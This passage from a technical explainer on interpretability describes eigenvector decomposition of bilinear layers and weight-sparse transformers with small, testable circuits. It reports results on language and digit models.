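Q_ik = ½ Σ_j (e · v_j) · (g_ij · w_kj + g_kj · w_ij)

Here g_ij and w_ij are the gate and linear weights from input i into unit j. Q combines all the units. It also avoids the problem with function-preserving changes, because two bilinear layers that give the same output for every input must have the same Q, even if their weights differ. None of the weight-only scores in the earlier sections has this property for networks with curved activation functions.

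Q may still have a million entries, so Pearce and colleagues break it down into eigenvectors, perpendicular directions u_m that each contribute separately:

Σ_m λ_m · (u_m · x)²

The eigenvalue λ_m gives the strength and sign of the contribution. For example, a single unit that computes x1 · x2 has the eigenvalues ½ and −½, because

x1 · x2 = ½ · ((x1 + x2)/√2)² − ½ · ((x1 − x2)/√2)²

If only one input is present, the two terms cancel. If both are 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0.

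Pearce and colleagues found almost this pattern in a small language model trained on children's stories. One output direction promotes words such as "good" after "not" in a negative context. Its two largest eigenvalues were 0.62 and −0.66. A feature for negative sentiment has little effect alone, because the terms for these two eigenvalues roughly cancel, but together with a negation it strongly activates the positive term. An approximation from these two terms had a correlation of 0.66 with the direction's actual activation, and 0.76 when that activation was large. They say they hand-picked this example. But in three language models, most of the output directions they checked had a correlation above 0.75 with an approximation from two eigenvectors, counting only cases where the direction was active.

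On handwritten digits, the leading eigenvectors for each digit looked like strokes of that digit. The top eigenvectors were also stable between training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, whereas hidden units often have no counterpart in another run. In networks trained without added noise, some eigenvectors concentrated on stray pixels at the edge of the image. Pearce and colleagues used these eigenvectors to build patterns that made the network misclassify digits, working from the weights alone.

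Bilinear language models seem to perform almost as well as standard gated ones. Those tested reached the same error for the same training time, and a marginally higher error for the same amount of data.

The main limitation is that the decomposition is exact only within one layer. Two bilinear layers in a row produce products of four inputs, and the formula no longer holds if there is normalisation between them. The method also requires a choice of output directions to analyse. In a network with one such layer, these can be the classes or words, but for the language models Pearce and colleagues took them from sparse autoencoders, which makes the analysis depend on data again. An eigenvector is also not guaranteed to represent a single idea.

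### Weight-sparse transformers

The other approach keeps the usual kind of layer but forces most of its weights to be exactly zero during training. A zero weight rules out a direct connection, as it did for the inputs of small networks. Having mostly zero weights also gives the entries of the vector a meaning of their own, because rotating the vectors, which is harmless in an ordinary model, would make most of the zeros nonzero.

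*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) measured the benefit of sparse weights by the size of circuits. A circuit is a small part of the model that can still perform a given task after the researchers remove everything else. On a set of simple tasks, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar prediction error. Removing only the circuit severely impaired performance, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

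The comparison matches models by prediction error, so it does not show how much larger a sparse model must be, or how much more compute it needs, to reach that error. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes such models as retaining "some language modeling capability", which suggests a real loss of capability.

The 2026 paper used two checks to test explanations of individual weights. It applied them to a sparse model trained on computer code, a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on short stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models passed, far more than in the dense ones. In a dense model, the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute something different to each, so a single explanation seldom fits.

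The language models in wide use are dense, so the 2025 work also included sparse models trained together with "bridges", linear maps that translate between a sparse model's vectors and those of an existing dense model. The training requires a model that combines layers from both to predict text well. A circuit found in the sparse model is then a candidate explanation for the dense one, and researchers can test it by changing the matching direction in the dense model.
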